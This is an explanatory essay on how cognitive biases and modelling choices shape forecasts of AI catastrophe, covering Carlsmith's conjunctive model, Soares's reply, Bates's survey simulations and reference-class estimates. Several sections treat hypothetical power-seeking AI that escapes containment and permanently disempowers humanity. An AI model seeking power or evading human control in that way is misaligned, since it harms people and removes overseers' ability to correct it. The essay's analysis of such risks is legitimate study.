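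People also have a good reason to like detail. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though less likely to be right, and a more specific forecast of AI risk has the same appeal. People may mistake that usefulness for probability. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that this fully explains the conjunction fallacy, because people also commit it when they estimate numbers or place bets.

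### Naming the parts of a category

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, and the judged probability of A against the alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the parts of a category usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes familiar ones more prominent. In a made-up example, if "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 3 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 12, the judged probability of a catastrophe is 3/15 = 20%. If someone names all five families of causes and the support for a catastrophe rises to 5, the judged probability rises to 5/17 = 29%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the world.

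With two outcomes, the formula always gives probabilities that add up to 100%. With more than two, people judge each outcome against a vague "anything else", which has less support than its parts would have if they were named. Their probabilities for all the outcomes therefore tend to add up to more than 100%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The average answers were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages total 164%. When 149 medical students in Toronto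 each judged the probability either that he would survive his hospital stay or that he would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%.

Telling people that their answers must total 100% doesn't remove the effect. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list lowered the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

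A longer description can seem less probable than a shorter one. In later experiments, students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than a version that spelled out unlikely natural causes. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, as if they were averaging the two. Adding a far-fetched cause to a list of plausible ones could therefore make an AI catastrophe seem less likely, even though an extra possible cause should never lower the total probability.

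### What a list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one in *Fault Trees* (1978) to test whether people notice missing causes. Their full tree for a car that won't start had six branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the six branches missing, so they should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems".

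The same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, report the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). The correct shares in this table come from similar people who saw the full tree.

| Participants | Missing branches | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
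| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the omitted causes' share to the causes that were still listed. Among students who saw the first shortened tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the two groups of students moved 16% and 28%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who know more about a subject neglect missing causes less, though they still don't adjust fully.

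The main reason seems to be that people can't easily think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared this explanation with two others and found that uncertainty about what "all other problems" covers adds to the effect. Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all, so a short list can lower the estimated chance of failure while raising each listed cause's share of it.

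### Imagining the end of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts deliberately imagine many futures. He asked political experts to think through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy (*Expert Political Judgment*, summarized in Econlib 2006). For Canada, the experts moved from the general idea of a break-up to more specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding and the rest of the country then falling apart.

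Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada totalled 158%. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen.

The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialized in the subject, according to *Mind Wide Open*, a later version of the same account. In Tetlock's terms, foxes draw on many ideas, while hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea. Hedgehogs dismissed the odder possibilities, so imagining them distorted their estimates less. This was an exception to Tetlock's general finding that foxes were better calibrated.

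This result should concern forecasters who spread their belief over many scenarios, since they are more likely to have a fox's habits. But ignoring odd possibilities helps only if they don't happen. Canada stayed together, and the hedgehogs might have looked worse in an exercise about a country that did break up.

People can also pick up vivid images without being asked to imagine anything. Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate how many people die each year from 41 causes. Their estimates implied that homicide killed nearly four times as many Americans as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed about twice as many as homicide. Two newspapers the researchers examined had published about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from all diseases. The press may have shaped readers' estimates, or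 editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

### One vivid story and a list of 24 risks

The story of Sable and *AI 2027* are both chains of plausible causes and effects, much like the Polish scenario but far longer. Either could reasonably raise someone's credence in loss of control if it showed them a route they had missed. But the family has to rise along with the story. If the spread forecaster gives loss of control 4%, then reads a novel and gives its exact plot 6%, he must raise loss of control to at least 6% or lower his figure for the plot. (Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is one way to check the plot, though it has problems of its own.)

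A few well-known stories can also make people underestimate other causes. Suppose a survey asks the spread forecaster to divide all AI catastrophes among loss of control, misuse and "anything else". By his own figures, the last group should get 60%, because it contains three of his five families. The first group of students gave "all other problems" about 30% of its correct share. If he did the same, he would give "anything else" 18%, and loss of control and misuse 41% each. The form of the question would have roughly doubled his estimates for those two, from 20% each.

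With long lists, the opposite danger is that the total will be too high. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and his colleagues judged their risks one at a time, so, much like the doctors in Tel Aviv, they considered one named possibility against unnamed alternatives. Because the 24 risks overlap, we can't tell from the total how much this inflated their answers.

The five families in the running example don't overlap, so exaggerating each one would inflate the total. If the spread forecaster judged them separately and exaggerated each as much as the doctors did on average, his total would rise from 20% to 33%. The doctors' figure may not carry over to AI, but even a much smaller effect would matter when comparing a survey that asks one question with one that asks 24.

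### How the answer format changes the answer

The answer format can matter more than the list. *Facts vs. Fears* includes an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses were. Each group estimated a different quantity, and the researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 patients.

| What people estimated | Influenza | Asthma | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
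| Deaths per 100,000 patients | 393 | 155 | 13,011 |
| Deaths among a stated number of patients | 6 | 12 | 3,666 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 14 | 131 |
| Survivors, given a stated number of deaths | 511 | 599 | 27,477 |
| Actual figure | 1 | 33 | 16,250 |

For heart attacks, the highest answer was 210 times the lowest. No format was reliably best. Proportionally, the first format came closest for heart attacks, the second for influenza and the third for asthma.

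Forecasts of human extinction have the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 100 experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of several kinds of catastrophe. The experts gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The organizers also surveyed the general public, whose estimates of extinction risk changed greatly depending on the answer format.

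Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the 6% and the 1% could be too high or too low. He still thought them worth recording so that people could compare them. That seems right for comparisons within one format, but a gap between surveys that used different formats may be only weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

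### People may also underrate what they can't picture

None of these experiments shows that estimates of AI catastrophe are too high overall. If naming the causes raises an estimate from 20% to 29%, the 29% might be too high, or the 20% might be too low because people overlooked real dangers. The Tel Aviv doctors' estimates were too high, since each group's average exceeded the frequency in the medical literature. The students with shortened fault trees underestimated the missing causes. Nobody has frequencies for AI catastrophes that would show which mistake is larger.

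Engineers have often overlooked routes to failure that seemed obvious afterwards. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not separated their cables. They also quote research on flood plain residents who struggled to imagine a flood larger than any they had experienced. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe because no particular story convinces them may be making a similar mistake.

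Stories also exaggerate the probability of some kinds of disaster relative to others. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A deliberate takeover by an AI is like the successful plan, while Barak's "hot mess", in which many lesser failures combine, is more like the failed one. Readers may therefore give too much probability to the takeover and too little to the mess, even if their total for the two is about right.

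### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a larger percentage for the second group. The share who made this error fell to 31% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, to 25% when they answered with numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

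The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer emphasized such results and, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, argued that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies. But frequencies don't remove every bias. In the fault-tree study, people were asked about every 100 failures and still neglected the missing causes. A forecaster who imagines 100 possible futures and counts the catastrophes has to invent those futures, and vivid ones may come to mind too often.

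Checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100% would have exposed the errors in Tel Aviv and in Tetlock's exercise, but not those of the doctors at Stanford, whose answers already had to total 100%. For the doctors, Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at the same level of detail, rather than weighing one specific diagnosis against a vague remainder. They also suggest spelling out the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence. For an AI forecast, that means describing the ways a catastrophe might not happen as fully as the ways it might happen.

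Scenarios can still help people find possibilities they would otherwise miss. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) proposes combining scenario planning with probability forecasts, so that people go beyond telling plausible stories and consider those stories when they forecast.

The order of the questions may matter too. If the spread forecaster judges each outcome separately, he might give 6% to each of the five families and 80% to no catastrophe, which adds up to 110%. Dividing every figure by 1.1 corrects the total and puts the probability of a catastrophe at 27%, but this assumes that he exaggerated every outcome by the same proportion. If he exaggerated only the five families, the right figure is 20%. The Toronto result suggests asking him first how likely a catastrophe is, since people's answers to two-way questions tend to add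 up to 100%, and then asking him to divide that probability among the families.

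## Does breaking a catastrophe into steps raise or lower the estimate?

A forecaster can break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates, instead of judging the catastrophe as a whole. This guards against the conjunction fallacy, but the choice of steps can greatly raise or lower the final estimate.

### Every step, or any route

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways to model the probability of a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. Real disasters can have both structures, for example if they happen when A and B both hold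 or when C holds.

For a conjunctive model with three steps, the calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities together is always correct, but small changes in them make a large difference to the result.

| Probability of each of six steps | Probability that all six happen |
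|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Few people can reliably tell an 80% feeling from a 90% one, yet the difference doubles the answer.

The result of a disjunctive model depends heavily on how the routes are related. Five independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. If the five are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them happen or none does, the total is only 5%. If no two can happen together, the total is 25%, the sum of the five chances. The probabilities of the five families in the running example can also be added, because each catastrophe counts only under its main cause.

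Positive correlation has the opposite effect in a conjunctive model, where it raises the estimate. Six steps that each have an overall probability of 50% have a 1.6% chance of all happening if they are independent, and a 50% chance if they always happen together. A forecaster who treats positively correlated events as independent will therefore get an estimate that is too low from a conjunctive model and too high from a disjunctive one.

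### Carlsmith's six conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known conjunctive model of AI risk, estimating the probability that six conditions would all hold by 2070. The model concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

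| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
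| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the result the most. For the first, Carlsmith expected fully safe systems to be very hard to build, but he was unsure how often dangerous ones would still look attractive, because testing would reveal many problems and developers would worry about regulation and liability. For the second, he saw a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his comparison) and the loss of all human power. He thought people might well get the problem under control before it went that far.

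His central estimate of 5% moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high figures for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also had a general sense that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong.

The 5% is a lower bound even for takeover by AI, because a takeover could happen without all six conditions. For example, researchers might build such a system out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The model leaves out misuse and other causes, so the relevant comparisons in the running example are the 16% and 4% for loss of control, not the 20% for all catastrophes.

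In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note about the change gives no new figures for the steps, but modest changes would have been enough. For instance, raising both 40% figures to 57% doubles the product.

He also checked whether the wording had influenced his answer. A version with only three steps again gave about 5%, and versions about avoiding catastrophe gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He acknowledged that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

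### Soares turns the model round

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, used the three-step version when he reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones take power from humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
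| All three | 5% | 77% |

Both men multiplied the probabilities of the same three steps, so the fifteenfold gap comes entirely from the values they chose. Most of the gap comes from their disagreement about whether dangerous systems, once built, would take over, and very little comes from when they expect the technology to arrive.

In 2022 Soares proposed the reverse model, in which survival requires many things to go right. For example, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, the team that builds the first very powerful AI must work well enough to apply the solution, and the world must coordinate. There must also be some way to use an aligned AI to prevent others from destroying the world. Any one of these failures could be enough for ruin. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, without counting misuse.

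The same middling probabilities give opposite answers in the two models. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen and each has a 70% chance, its probability is 12%. If survival needs six things with the same chances, the probability of a catastrophe is 88%. Neither form is logically preferable, because a forecaster can turn one into the other. For example, a catastrophe that needs six things to happen is avoided if any one of them fails.

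Soares knew that his conditions weren't independent. A very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and a world competent enough to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others. He therefore accepted that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He remained pessimistic because he thought governments had shown little of that competence, citing the American response to Covid-19.

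One reply to Soares is that doom is also conjunctive. Before any particular AI system can cause a catastrophe, it must have goals that give it a reason to seize power, its makers must fail to align it, it must gain access to the outside world, and it must be strong enough to win. One critic gave these steps 35%, 25%, 75% and 80% for the first such project, which multiply to about 5%. But people will build many powerful systems and have to avoid disaster with every one, so the critic put the overall risk at about 25%. Five or six independent projects at 5% each would reach that total. The real risks are probably correlated, since a method that keeps one system safe is likely to help with the next.

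### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should never estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. His *Multiple stage fallacy* starts with a prediction by the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination.

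By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. A candidate who survives four stages he was expected to struggle with is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances at the remaining stages should be higher. Using 75% for the last two stages together would have raised Silver's original product from 1.6% to 4.7%. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also attributes the mistake to ignoring the dependence between stages.

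*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* points out that every candidate faces difficulties, not just Trump. If Silver had given each of the 17 major Republican candidates a 50% chance at each of six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would have added up to only 27%, even though one of them was almost certain to win it.

Yudkowsky describes three common mistakes:

- **People don't condition on the earlier steps.** Even those who know they should do this find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier steps had really happened.
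- **They leave out other routes.** An outcome may not need every step on the list.
- **They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.** Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

Carlsmith avoided some of this by stating each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions held, and by allowing for other routes. It's harder to know whether he imagined the earlier conditions fully enough. By the fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so people have presumably failed to act on smaller warnings. That is evidence about how well they would respond to a larger one. Someone who raised the fifth figure from 40% to 70% for this reason would get 9% overall.

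The same mistakes exaggerate the danger if the list is of things that must go right. A pessimist who keeps adding conditions for survival, and never gives any of them a probability as high as 99%, can make survival look almost impossible.

### The case for using steps anyway

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends breaking an estimate into steps. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his figures were all conditional on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He also had no motive to make the answer low, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

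He did accept part of the criticism. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having happened, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. An early version of his model also had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman argues that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses often predict sales by estimating what share of potential customers will get through each stage before a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can check each stage against thousands of customers, and nobody has comparable data for Carlsmith's conditions. A better argument for using steps on AI risk is Carlsmith's point that a single overall guess can hide how many things need to happen. The steps also show where people disagree, as they did for Carlsmith and Soares.

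A small survey gives some idea of how much the steps change people's answers. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely an uncontrolled AI is to cause a catastrophe if human-level AI is invented. They also gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's.

| | Asked directly | Product of the average steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
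| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Breaking the catastrophe into steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this, or people may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. The effect is much smaller than the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates.

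### Bates's 5,000 simulations

Bates, a health economist, focused mainly on uncertainty about the steps, because the respondents' answers varied widely. The essay's method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no sign of alien civilizations. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. The six answers usually came from several people.

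About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. The results are lopsided because one low answer is enough to make the product low, however high the others are. For example, if four steps are at 60%, one is at 10% and the sixth is certain, the product is 1.3%.

Bates's headline estimate was a risk of 1.6%, far below the 18.7% from multiplying the average probabilities of the steps. Bates got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back into a probability. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and small numbers affect it much more than they affect the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks was 9.65%, about six times the headline estimate.

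### Averaging over possible worlds

A simple case shows which mean to use. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it's easy, the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and if it's hard, the risk is 49%. The geometric mean of the two risks is √(0.01 × 0.49) = 7%. (Averaging the odds as Bates did gives 9%.)

The probability she should state is 25%. In 200 worlds like this, about 100 would be the easy kind, with one catastrophe among them, and about 100 would be the hard kind, with 49. That makes 50 catastrophes in 200 worlds. This is the risk in each world weighted by that world's probability:

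P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.25.

If she announced 7% instead, she should expect about 0.23 bits more surprise than if she announced 25%.

Bates's own results also show that 1.6% can't be the overall probability. If 5% of the worlds we might live in have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to that figure.

Bates describes the simulations as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. On that description, only the ordinary mean gives the probability of a catastrophe, though Bates thought there was a plausible case for either the ordinary mean or the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds has performed well in some tests of a different task, combining several people's forecasts on the same question.

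Mixing different people's answers lowers the result further. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two more combinations, both at 9%, and the mean of all four is 25%. Mixing treats optimism about one step as unrelated to optimism about the next, but people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the others. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the ordinary mean was about 17%, compared with 9.65% for the mixed answers.

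Uncertainty about the steps therefore doesn't by itself lower the overall probability. If the uncertainties are independent, the overall probability is the product of the steps' mean probabilities, as in the mixed case above, where 50% × 50% = 25%. If they are positively correlated, the overall probability is higher than that product.

### What the low-risk worlds are good for

Bates is right that a middling probability can hide the difference between a fairly safe world and a very dangerous one. In the example with risks of 1% and 49%, the dangerous world accounts for 98% of the probability of catastrophe. The forecaster should still say 25%, but she should also want to find out which world she is in. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk but is worth its cost only if the risk is above 10%. At 25% she should adopt it, but good evidence that AI is easy to control would let her save the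 cost. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% whether or not AI is easy to control would have no use for that evidence.

In the final version of the essay, Bates suggests that the most useful thing to learn is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The self-described experts and the full group also differed most on this step. The experts gave such an AI a 76% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, while all respondents gave it 57% on average.

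Bates's stronger claim, that we probably live in a low-risk world, doesn't follow from the survey. The simulations measure how much 42 people disagreed, which may have little to do with how the risk varies between possible worlds. Someone who answers 50% for a step may be sure it's a toss-up or torn between 1% and 99%, and the survey recorded both as 50%. To show that low-risk worlds are likely, a forecaster would have to say what would make a world low-risk, how probable that is, and how much risk would remain if it were true.

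## What should a forecaster say when there is almost no evidence?

Carlsmith and Soares broke an AI catastrophe into the same steps, but Carlsmith's probabilities multiplied to about 5% and Soares's to 77%. No one has a record of earlier cases to show whose figures are better. Several writers have tried to draw conclusions from this lack of evidence itself, variously judging AI catastrophe to be a remote possibility, an even chance or almost a certainty.

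### Three conclusions from the same ignorance

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommends "radical agnosticism". His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radically new technology. People at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had no real idea what would follow.
2. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely.
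3. Human extinction through AI is one specific scenario.
4. It is therefore a distant possibility like all the others, and shouldn't impress us much.

Cowen adds that people who argue about extinction at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than how a society will hold together. He still expects AI to cause great upheaval and has funded work on alignment. Separately, he argues for going ahead with AI because the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option.

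The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander considers three readings of the argument and tests the first two on a hypothetical case in which a 100-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

If Cowen means that inventions have never wiped out humanity, we shouldn't worry about the starship either, because no starship ever has. If he means that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by listing additional harmless reasons for its visit. If he means that we should treat an unproven danger as zero, he is repeating a mistake from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors found the lack of studies on human-to-human transmission reassuring.

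Alexander says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. His own figure for extinction from AI is 33%.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out and then criticizes a third argument, which implies that doom is nearly certain. According to this argument, a superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible sets of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. Unless training strongly favours those few, the AI will probably have other goals, and everyone will die.

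### Equal shares of what?

All three arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The possibilities are possible futures in Cowen's argument, on Alexander's second reading of it, the truth or falsity of one statement in Alexander's, and goals in the third. The principle can give almost any probability, depending on how someone divides up the possible outcomes.

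| How someone divides the future | Share for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| The five families of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 5 of 6 = 83% |
| The five families, five ways for things to go well | 5 of 10 = 50% |
| Extinction, 99 other futures | 1 of 100 = 1% |

Each list can be complete and free of overlaps, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer one. Alexander makes this objection to the hundred futures, since nothing guarantees that the items are equally specific or equally likely. But his 50% rule has the same weakness if someone applies it to several related statements. A person who knew nothing about the severity of AI disasters might give 50% to at least 50 deaths, 50% to at least a million and 50% to the death of a tenth of humanity. Together these imply that a disaster that kills at least 50 people is certain to kill a tenth of humanity.

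A forecaster who defaults to 50% will also get different answers depending on the period the question covers. A 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years implies a risk of about 6.7% a year, if the risk is constant. But a 50% chance in each year implies a 99.9% chance over the ten years, if the years are independent.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry, to illustrate the problem. The probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how someone chooses the chord. It is 1/3 if they pick two random points on the circle, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of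 AI goals that are friendly depends on how someone lists the goals, and AI developers don't pick goals from a list at random.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that counting arguments have already failed in machine learning. They discuss a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of ways to answer all 100 million possible problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and hardly any of these ways do well on the other problems. A counting argument therefore predicts that the network will memorize its examples and fail at everything else, but in practice such networks learn to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that do perfectly on their examples and no better than chance on new ones, so the bad solutions exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

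The addition network's result is strong evidence against assigning equal probability to everything a network could learn. It is weaker evidence that an AI's goals will be friendly, because the network only had to solve new problems much like its examples, while the worry about AI goals is about situations unlike any in training, such as a real chance to seize power. Researchers still need to study what training favours.

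Belrose and Pope mention the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. For example, a forecaster who thinks an AI's goals explain its behaviour might assign equal probability to each possible goal, but not to each possible behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject this too, because they think "goals" are mostly a way people summarize behaviour. Even under Huemer's rule, forecasters would have to agree on how AI works before they could agree on which possibilities to treat as equally likely.

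### People drift towards equal shares

Forecasters seldom apply the principle of indifference openly, but it seems to influence them anyway. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever events the questioner lists, which they call partition dependence. They think people typically start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

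*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind, which combines the support for an event with a term for the even split. In a simple version, someone whose considered credence is p, and who sees a list of n outcomes, states

(1 − λ)p + λ/n,

where λ is the weight they give to equal shares. Take a forecaster who would give catastrophe 20% on reflection and has a λ of 0.3 (an invented figure). If the list has two outcomes, the forecaster states 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%. If the list has the five families and "no catastrophe", the stated figures for the families add up to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 83% = 39%.

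A questioner can also use the model to correct the answers. Asking both ways would produce a gap of 10 points, which in the model equals λ × (5/6 − 1/2), so λ is 0.3. Working backwards from either answer then gives 20%. This depends on the forecaster having the same λ both times and not remembering the first answer. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016), Prava, Clemen and colleagues found that careful questionnaire design didn't remove the bias, so they also proposed correcting answers with a model.

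### Reference classes

A forecaster can try to find a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to provide a starting frequency, but it is hard to choose one. Alexander imagines an optimist who says that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, so the frequency is about 0%. A pessimist replies that about a dozen human ancestor species each produced a more intelligent successor that wiped it out, so the frequency is about 100%. Bloggers call this "reference class tennis".

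Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, thinks comparing reference classes is still informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results may narrow the range of reasonable estimates. He collected dozens of estimates for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. These are his results for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
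|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more capable one arrived | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

His estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimates of the share of people's current resources that AI would control were much higher, between 5% and 60%.

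The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to serve as a forecast, but someone who puts the chance of extinction far outside it, at one in a billion or 90%, needs an argument about AI in particular and can't just appeal to what usually happens. The reported averages run from about 0.03% to 4%, and much of that gap comes from the choice between geometric and ordinary means. For someone who treats the reference classes as rival guesses about what kind of event AI is, the ordinary mean, about 4%, is the right one, for the same reason as in the example of worlds where AI is easy or hard to control.

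In the species class, the same evidence about extinct animals gives very different estimates depending on whether the forecaster judges that AI resembles humans, great apes or primates in general. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also divides that figure by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, which gives 6%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.1%.

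Deaths caused by AI may be the least useful reference class for forecasting an AI catastrophe, though they are the closest to the subject. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

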